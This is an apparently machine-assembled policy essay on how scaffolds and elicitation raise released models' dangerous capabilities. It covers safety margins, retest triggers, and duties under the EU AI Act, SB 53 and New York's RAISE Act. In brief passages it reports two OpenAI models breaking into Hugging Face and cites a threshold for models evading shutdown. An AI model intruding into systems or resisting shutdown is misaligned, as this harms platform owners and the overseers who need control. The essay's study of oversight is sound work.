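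*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the start of EU enforcement, quotes Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum, who thinks that no single party can carry the responsibility and that the organisations that offer the final application, the companies that supply the underlying technology and governments all have a part. Basso is probably right, but if no one assigns the tasks, each party can assume that another is running the retest.

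### A reasonable margin and a prompt response

A middle view is that the developer answers for having a reasonable margin at release, and for reacting once it knows about a gain. In the earlier example, a model scores 40 against a threshold of 60, and its developer expects later scaffolds to add 12 points, but one adds 25. If the forecast of 12 was consistent with the gains found in earlier models, the developer did nothing wrong by releasing the model. But once it learns that the model scores 65, it has to add safeguards or withdraw the model.

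This view asks the developer only for things it can do, but if the duty to react starts only when the developer knows of a gain, it is better off not looking. "Knows" therefore has to include what the developer would have learned from ordinary checks, such as rerunning its tests with popular new scaffolds. Judging whether a margin was "reasonable" also requires a forecast written down before release, since almost any margin can look reasonable to the developer that chose it.

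Under the middle view, only the attacker is at fault if they use the new scaffold before the developer could have reacted, such as the day after it appears. The victims may then recover nothing. A legislature could make the developer pay anyway, on the grounds that developers can insure themselves and raise their prices. That would be a decision about who should bear a loss that wasn't the developer's fault, and it would bring back the worry about discouraging release.

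### When the weights are public

A developer that has published a model's weights has none of this control, so it must rely almost entirely on the safety margin for protection. That margin must also cover any gains outsiders make by fine-tuning the model.

It makes sense to judge a developer on its decision to publish a model, and more strictly than if it had kept the model on its own servers. One could argue that its responsibility should end with publication, because nobody should answer for what they can't control, but the developer gave up that control by choice, knowing that it couldn't get it back.

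Suppose that the model with 20 points of margin gains 12 points every six months, or 2 a month:

*time until the margin runs out = 20 ÷ 2 = 10 months*

If the model is hosted, a retest after six months would show that it had reached 52, and the company would have four months to prepare better safeguards. The company would get the same warning if the weights were public, but could do little to prevent the trouble ahead. Real gains arrive less steadily, but a margin wide enough for a hosted model can still be too narrow for one with public weights.

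One advantage of publishing the weights is that outsiders can retest the model without anyone's permission and may find a gain sooner. The developer can still warn governments and give defenders tools. Before publishing, it could also host the model for some months, see what users achieve with it, and release the weights only if enough of the margin is left.

### What the EU's code requires

The EU's AI Act puts the main duties on a model's provider, normally the company that developed it and put it on the market. The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

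A provider can show that it complies by following the voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider that doesn't follow the code must show compliance in another way, and may receive more requests for information and access. In either case, it must assess systemic risk continuously throughout the model's life. The Commission treats all of a provider's later updates to a model as part of the same model, so it would probably have counted the March and June versions of GPT-4 as one.

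Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's published code must define "measurable" levels of risk based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must then apply a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must allow for changes in the sources of risk, such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment", which plainly include gains made after release. However, the code doesn't specify a size, unit or method for the margin.

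Signatories must also consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when setting the margin. A company whose last model gained 25 points after release would struggle to justify a margin of 20 for the next one. This requirement could become a useful check, but only if companies measure how much their models gain after release, and hardly any have published such figures.

A signatory must gather information about the model's capabilities for as long as the model is on the market. The code suggests methods such as bug bounties, public leaderboards, and watching software repositories and forums. The signatory must also run lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, which it can define by time or inference compute.

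The company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator who has built a new scaffold could use this access to measure the gain without refusals interfering. The company doesn't have to provide this access for a model that counts as no riskier than one it has already assessed.

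Before release, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report must contain "details of the safety margins incorporated" and the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think those reasons have been materially undermined. Examples include a material change in capabilities through "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute", and a change in how AI systems use the model. OpenAI's version of this list mentions only integrations in OpenAI's own systems. The Commission's wording has no such limit, so it more easily covers a scaffold built by an outsider.

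An update requires a new full assessment, although the company can reuse the parts of the earlier one that are still valid. If the risk is no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must add safeguards, assess again, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

The deadline is vague, since a company should finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the grounds for one. The public may also never see the safety margin, because the company sends the full report only to the AI Office and has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

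A gain in one model can change what a company must do about other models. A signatory may skip some steps for a model that is no riskier than a reference model it has already assessed. If a new scaffold makes the reference model's risk unacceptable, the signatory has six months to find another reference or assess the dependent model in full, which is a long time to rely on a comparison that no longer shows the model's risk to be acceptable.

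### Whether the builder of a scaffold takes over the duty

The Commission also had to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. In the guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computation as the indicator:

*training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model*

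If the modifier can't learn or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations.

A scaffold needs no training compute, so building one doesn't count toward the limit, however much capability it adds. Most fine-tuning also falls far below the limit, since Davidson and colleagues' estimate of under 1 percent is less than a thirtieth of it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes cases above the limit as exceptional.

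Although the one-third figure is only indicative, a developer probably couldn't argue successfully that a scaffold which adds 25 points has significantly changed the model's capabilities, because a scaffold doesn't modify the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who builds a model into a product may be the provider of an AI *system*, which brings separate duties, while the developer remains the provider of the model. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

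The Commission justifies the limit partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications would change the risk. This suggests that a provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, though the Commission doesn't say so. The code supports this reading, since its signatories accept that they should consider, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the software others may integrate a model into and the computing resources available when it runs.

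So the duty stays with the developer, which seems right for a hosted model. But a well-funded company could build a scaffold that greatly increases a dangerous capability and have none of a model provider's duties.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2027 as the compliance deadline for models released before August 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4.

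The AI Office started quickly. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates its first formal requests to 24 August and reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September, after incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesperson said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

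Even with these powers, the Commission may still not hear of a gain in time. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit. 高 reports that when two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, a leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. A new scaffold is harder to notice than a break-in. But anyone can now submit a complaint to the AI Office, including a researcher who has measured a gain.

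### California and New York

The two American states with laws on frontier models instead require large developers to keep their own promises. The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and comply with a framework that covers its thresholds, safeguards and use of outside testers, but the framework doesn't have to include a safety margin.

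A California court could therefore hold a developer to a margin in its framework, but a developer whose framework has no margin has no such commitment to violate. If a framework promises "appropriate" margins, as OpenAI's does, a court would first have to decide what is appropriate. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. If its margin proves too narrow, it can delete the margin instead of widening it. The law thus gives companies a reason to prefer vague promises. Anthropic gave other reasons for version 3.0 of its policy, but dropping the "surprising advances" test also left California with less to enforce.

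SB 53 imposes no general duty on a company to revise its assessment when outsiders get more capability from a model. A company must publish a new report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, but an outsider's scaffold doesn't count as either. The company must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a demonstration that hurts nobody would not normally count as one. If the company's own framework includes a retest, as Microsoft's does every six months, its duty to comply with the framework covers the retest.

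The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". An attacker's use of a scaffold therefore doesn't by itself exempt the developer from the law.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), large developers must also comply with their own frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that lawmakers cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation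 and $3 million for each later one.

The amendment also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm, and that person could be the builder of a scaffold. The clause doesn't settle whether the argument would succeed. Because it concerns responsibility for harm, it wouldn't obviously excuse a company that had broken its own framework. Victims can't sue under the Act itself. A new state office can write further rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, which could include reports of gains that outsiders find.

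### A scaffold published after five months

Suppose a large developer follows the EU's code and releases a hosted model on 1 July 2026. The model scores 40 in testing, the threshold is 60, and the developer has told the AI Office that it expects gains of up to 12 points. On 1 December a university team publishes a free scaffold that raises the model's score to 65, but nobody has misused it yet.

| Rules | In force on 1 December? | Is the gain itself a violation? | Must the company reassess the model? | Maximum penalty |
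|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes | No, if the margin was appropriate | Yes, in a "reasonable" time | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| SB 53 | Yes | Only if it breaks the company's framework | Only if the framework requires it | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | No, from 1 January | Only if it breaks the company's framework | Only if the framework requires it | $1 million, then $3 million |

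In the EU, the company remains the provider, because the university team did no training. Its duty to update the report starts when it becomes aware of the gain. The company would find it hard to claim ignorance for long, because the code suggests watching software repositories as one method of monitoring. The university team could also write to the company or complain to the AI Office.

The company must then repeat its assessment. At 65 the model is over the threshold, so the company has to strengthen its safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model. It can't wait for the report's six-monthly update, due around 1 January. A company may skip that update if it will release a more capable model within a month, but this exception doesn't apply once its reasons for accepting the risk have been undermined.

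Whether the company had broken the rules in July depends on whether its 20-point margin was defensible. It was if the company's earlier models had gained about 12 points after release, but probably not if one of them had gained 25. The AI Office could request the records and test the model itself. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

In California, the outcome depends on the company's framework. If the company promised only that models would score at least 20 points below the threshold at release, it kept that promise and has no duty to act in December. If it promised to keep every released model below the threshold, it is now in breach. Under OpenAI's promise to reassess "as needed", whether the company had to act would be debatable. Anthropic's old clause 2d would probably have required it to stop accepting new customers.

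SB 53 also prohibits the company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the company kept telling customers in mid-December that the model was below the threshold, it could hardly rely on that exception.

In New York, the company has no duties under the RAISE Act until 1 January. After that, its position would be much the same as in California, except that repeated violations could cost more.

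If the company had published the weights on 1 July, it would still have to reassess the model under the EU's rules, because the Act's open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk. It could take down its download page, but other people would keep their copies. Under the European Commission's code, monitoring lasts until the model is retired from the market. A company could read this to mean that its duty to monitor ends when it stops offering the download, even if thousands of people are still running the model with the new scaffold.

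## Setting a margin and a retest schedule that others can check

A company that wants to defend its margin with evidence from earlier models needs to collect that evidence, and could start with its next model. Before release, it would choose a unit for the margin, work out how long the margin has to last, and forecast what people will get out of the model in that time. It would also add an allowance for surprises and name the events that would trigger a retest. Outsiders who can read these choices don't have to guess afterwards what the company expected.

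### The unit and the period

Points on a test are the easiest unit to check, because anyone with the test and the model can repeat the measurement, but they are of little use when models score near the maximum. Anthropic tests its models on 35 hacking exercises from a benchmark called Cybench. A summary by hugobowne lists scores of 89 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100 percent for Opus 4.6, and Rathod (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview also solved every exercise. The benchmark therefore can't measure how much stronger Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6, or what a new scaffold would add to either.

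An alternative, which METR discussed in its 2024 experiment, is to measure gains in model generations. METR's improvements to GPT-4 added 8 points, compared with 26 for the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, so they were worth roughly 0.3 of a generation. METR warned that this could be too low because it had developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4, which may have made the step between the two models look bigger than it was. Generations also differ in size, so 0.3 of a generation may not always represent the same gain.

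Compute-equivalent gain suits a threshold that a developer has expressed in training computation, but a checker has to convert every test score first. Time horizons avoid the conversion. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for a model to speed up AI research tenfold or to keep itself running while evading shutdown. That puts the distance at no less than

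*20 hours ÷ 2.7 hours ≈ 7.4*

A developer could publish this ratio, and an outsider could rerun the tasks with a new scaffold to see how much of the margin was left. The ratio seems the best unit for software and hacking, where testers can time people on the same tasks. It is much harder to put a time on helping a novice make a weapon, so in biology a developer may have to settle for a margin in points on several tests.

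The margin has to cover the time from the test, which may be weeks before release, until the developer can act on the next result. When a model is near a threshold, testing it for the skills whose lack holds attackers back takes a few days to a couple of weeks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and longer if the first findings need follow-up. Adding safeguards also takes time, so a developer that tests every six months may need seven or eight months of margin. If it has published the weights, the margin must cover as long as people use them.

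### Forecasting later gains

The hardest number to estimate is how much more capability people will get out of an unchanged model. Eli and Joel, two researchers working with SaferAI, which assesses the risks of frontier models, tried to use Davidson and colleagues' estimates to work out how fast the total compute-equivalent gain grows as people add more enhancements to the same base model.

They estimated very rough rates and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. Many of their inputs were guesses, and they had to assume an "average task" they couldn't define well. They also didn't know how enhancements combine. Two techniques that each give a threefold gain might give ninefold together, or barely more than threefold, and over a year that difference could determine whether a margin is large enough. They wanted experiments on tests of dangerous capabilities, which would not require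 defining an average task or converting gains into training computation.

Test scores are easier to forecast. In 2025, researchers compared six ways to forecast them for AI agents. The simplest methods predicted a model's benchmark score directly from its release date or training computation. Others first predicted a general measure of the model's capability, then used that to predict the score. The researchers made one forecast for general-purpose agents with little elicitation and another for agents with a lot. The table compares their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software fixes, with the results.

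| Elicitation | Forecast for early 2026 | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 76.8% (February 2026) |
| High | 85% | 80.9% (end of 2025) |
| Difference | 30 points | 4 points |

The low-elicitation result comes from *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026), which describes a run of current models in one small agent, all given the same instructions. The other result is the best 2025 score given in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The two results come from different dates and testers, so the four-point difference between them is only approximate. Still, the high forecast was nearly right, and the low forecast was 22 points too low because models in a simple scaffold did far better than the forecasters had expected.

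Results from later in 2026 are consistent with this. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses a simple scaffold that gives models only a command line, and by September Claude Opus 5 had scored 97 percent with it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6 percent with the simple scaffold and 85.8 percent in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 6 points higher with the simple scaffold than in Codex. A developer that had set its margin by the forecast 30-point difference would have left far more room for scaffolds than coding tasks turned out to need, which is a safe mistake but costs money.

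Forecasts of AI hacking ability have tended to be too low, which is the dangerous direction. Epoch AI reports on a survey of 421 people who predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast was close for machine-learning research and mathematics and 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, but on the hacking benchmark Cybench they predicted 62 percent and models reached 82. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores. AISI first estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles about every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Experience doesn't prevent such errors. In Planned Obsolescence's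 *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes software forecasts made on 14 January 2026 that already looked much too conservative a month later.

These forecasts cover the best model available on a given date, so they combine gains from better elicitation with gains from better weights. Setting a margin requires measuring the elicitation gains alone. The obvious way to do that is to keep an old model and rerun it every few months with the best scaffold available at the time. Epoch AI came close to this in February 2026, when it upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified, re-evaluated key models and found significantly higher scores. But according to its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI changed the test environment and the token limits at the same time, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from the scaffold.

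Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a method in which a developer's testers stand in for attackers and are good enough that no attacker should do better. This method fails for a model with public weights, because no team can stand in for everyone who does machine-learning research. In that case, the paper recommends that the developer forecast how techniques will improve and repeat its elicitation on a set-up at least as dangerous as the model's current use.

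A forecast used to set a safety margin should be a cautious upper estimate with a date, like the one METR produced for OpenAI's models. METR resampled its data many times, calculated a growth rate and a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from each sample, and projected them forward. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally before the release. It then took the value that only 2.5 percent of the projections exceeded, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon.

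AIgazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex hits 6.5-hour task success horizon per METR analysis* reports a later measurement of 2.4 times the earlier model's horizon, well within this limit. METR's projection was about new models and assumed no breakthrough, so it doesn't show how much an old model would gain. But a developer could apply the same procedure to retests of one model.

### An invented example

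Suppose a developer finds that its model is a factor of 6 below a threshold, measured in effective compute. The developer expects better elicitation to add 10 percent a month, and allows for one unexpected technique that triples the model's effective compute at once. These figures are invented.

*margin needed = (1 + monthly growth)^months × allowance for a surprise*

*after 6 months: 1.10⁶ × 3 ≈ 1.8 × 3 ≈ 5.3*

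*after 12 months: 1.10¹² × 3 ≈ 3.1 × 3 ≈ 9.4*

Under these assumptions, a sixfold margin lasts about 7.3 months, so it is enough if the developer tests again after six months but not if it waits a year. If the retest starts at six months and takes two weeks, the developer has a little over three weeks left to add safeguards. If the developer had published the weights and wanted the margin to last two years, it would have needed a factor of about 30.

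The answer changes a lot with the monthly rate:

| Growth a month | Needed after 6 months | Needed after 12 months | A sixfold margin holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 | 5.4 | Over a year |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.4 | About 7 months |
| 15% | 6.9 | 16 | About 5 months |

Six months is too long to wait between tests if effective compute grows by more than 12.2 percent a month. The assumed 10 percent is close to Anthropic's informal 2024 estimate that post-training enhancements multiply effective compute by 3 each year. But nobody has measured the rate for an unchanged model well enough to tell 10 percent from 13.

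The allowance for a surprise is no more certain. A factor of 3 is more than most of Davidson and colleagues' recalculated gains for step-by-step prompting, but less than the 5 to 20 they reported for some other enhancements. With an allowance of 5, the model would need a margin of 8.9 for six months. A longer period gives more time for a second surprise, so the yearly figure of 9.4 is probably too low even if the monthly rate is right. Any ability that the original test missed would also use up part of the margin.

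No one knows the inputs precisely, so the developer's best protection is to shorten the time between tests. At 15 percent a month, testing every three months would need a margin of 4.6, which leaves some room for error in either input.

### What should force a retest

A fixed date is the simplest trigger for a retest, because anyone can see whether the developer missed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Google's policy 10 percent for evaluation frequency, objecting that the timing should not depend on noticing a jump in capability, since by then the jump may be larger than the safeguards can handle.

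A date alone leaves the developer exposed in between. Suppose that the threefold surprise in the example arrives after two months:

*margin left = 6 ÷ (1.10² × 3) ≈ 1.7*

The model is still below the threshold, and ordinary growth would leave it just below at six months. But the developer has used up its allowance for unexpected gains, so another one could take the model over the threshold. The developer should retest at once or add safeguards, even though the margin has been large enough so far.

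The developer needs a trigger for retesting that is tied to new techniques, but it can't retest after every software release. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Don't Blame the LLM* that five popular coding agents together average about 52 releases a week, and that one of them, Codex CLI, had 518 in 293 days. Most of these changes surely make no difference to a weapons test. The developer could screen the important ones with a small set of tasks, and run its full tests when a technique improves the result by an amount the developer has announced in advance, such as a factor of 1.5.

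The screen should include tasks from each dangerous field and record cost, which varied far more than scores did in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. The main weakness of this trigger is that it works only for techniques the developer hears about, and attackers have no reason to publish theirs.

Developers can also pay outsiders to look for capabilities they have missed. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how Palisade Research tried this in March 2025. Palisade offered $7,500 in prizes for AI agents that competed with human teams in a 48-hour hacking contest. Its staff had picked 20 challenges and expected AI to solve about half, based on how their own earlier agent had performed. That agent solved 14. Four of the seven AI entries solved 19, and the best of them ranked 20th among 403 registered teams.

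One team spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another spent 17 hours, but both solved 19 challenges. Palisade's second entry, the ordinary Claude Code product with instructions for this kind of contest, also solved 19. An in-house tester who tried a current product would therefore have matched these teams' results. The contest was valuable because it showed in two days that Palisade's earlier agent was out of date.

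In a larger and harder contest later that month, the best AI entry was an agent called CAI, which solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished 859th of 8,129 teams. *CAI* (2025) adds that its developers switched the agent off after three hours, when it was in 22nd place. Palisade's Claude Code entry solved only 5 challenges, mostly because Palisade hadn't designed it to connect to other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. A poor contest result is therefore no better as an upper limit on capability than a poor result in the developer's own tests.

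Palisade also had trouble recruiting. It invited nine companies that build hacking agents, and none accepted, though one uninvited company asked to join. Petrov and Volkov suspect such companies don't need the publicity. A bigger prize might attract them, but some would still prefer to keep their best methods for customers.

Palisade compared complete agents, so its results don't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. To check a margin, a developer would have to name one dated version of its model, publish its own score and pay for improvements on that score. It could hold such a contest a month before each scheduled retest and use the winning methods in the retest. For biology, it would need vetted entrants and harmless substitute tasks, which would make the contest smaller and slower.

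### What a developer must publish

An outsider can't repeat a test from its score alone. The table lists the minimum information they need, with values for the invented model.

| Item | Invented entry | Use to a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model X, 1 June | Rules out changed weights |
| Test date | 10 June | Separates later techniques from ones that already existed |
| Scaffold | Simple loop with command line and browser, version 2.1 | Gives the starting point for measuring a gain |
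| Budget | 50 million tokens, 10 attempts per task | Separates a better technique from more computation |
| Score | 32%, range 27 to 37 | Can be compared with a new run |
| Distance to threshold | Threshold at 60%, about a factor of 6 | Shows how large a gain would matter |
| Forecast | 10% a month and one threefold surprise | Shows later whether a gain was within expectations |
| Next test | 10 December, or after a 1.5-fold gain on the screening tasks | Makes a missed test visible |

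Good benchmark operators routinely do most of this. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI publishes its instructions to the model, the tools, the token limits and a dated list of changes, and explains why it leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks. A coding benchmark has no danger threshold, so Epoch AI cannot report a distance to one. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max provides the missing information: a score with its range, a dated projection, and a level that METR considered still safe. A developer could combine the two formats on a single page.

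Developers are least likely to volunteer the forecast, because it can embarrass them. It is also the one item that would have settled the dispute over what counted as a "surprising" advance under Anthropic's old policy.

### Cost, secrecy and false precision

Retesting old models with automated benchmarks is cheap. Running all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs about $650 at the $1.29 per task that Vals AI recorded for Claude Opus 5. The Frontier Model Forum says that comparisons based mostly on automated benchmarks take days, but it calls trials with novices extremely resource-intensive. It suggests running those trials periodically to judge the general level of risk, then applying the findings to representative models.

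A developer could follow that advice by repeating the trials once a year with one representative model and the best current scaffold, and using cheaper tests in between. It can also skip models it has retired or that already have the stronger safeguards, unless they are near the next threshold. For the rest, the developer would have to hire more skilled testers or give outside testers standing access.

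A more serious concern is that publishing the scaffold for a hacking test could help hackers, and a list of distances would show them which model to work on. But a checker doesn't need everything to be public. The developer could give the scaffold and the dangerous tasks to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters them, so the evaluator could confirm years later which scaffold the developer had used. The public version could give the distance as a range, such as "between 4 and 8".

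METR's work with OpenAI shows that some outside review is practical. OpenAI gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind its forecast and assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR published a summary of these assurances but had not verified them. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report, so readers must trust the company more than they would with an independent audit.

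Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer because of the objection about false precision, and the measurements support that objection. A 20-hour horizon is 16 times the lower end of METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 3.4 times the upper end. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that METR's ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable.

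A developer can deal with much of this by publishing the range and basing its retest schedule on the unfavourable end. With a margin of 3.4 and the assumptions of the invented example, it would have to test again after about six weeks or add safeguards now. This is inconvenient, but with such uncertain measurements the developer doesn't know that it has more time.

Even a careful range isn't an upper bound, as Barnett and Thiergart would point out. A published margin is only the gain the developer has prepared for. If the developer allowed for a factor of 1.8 over six months and the model gains a factor of 2.5, the forecast was wrong, and the developer has a measured figure to use for the next model.
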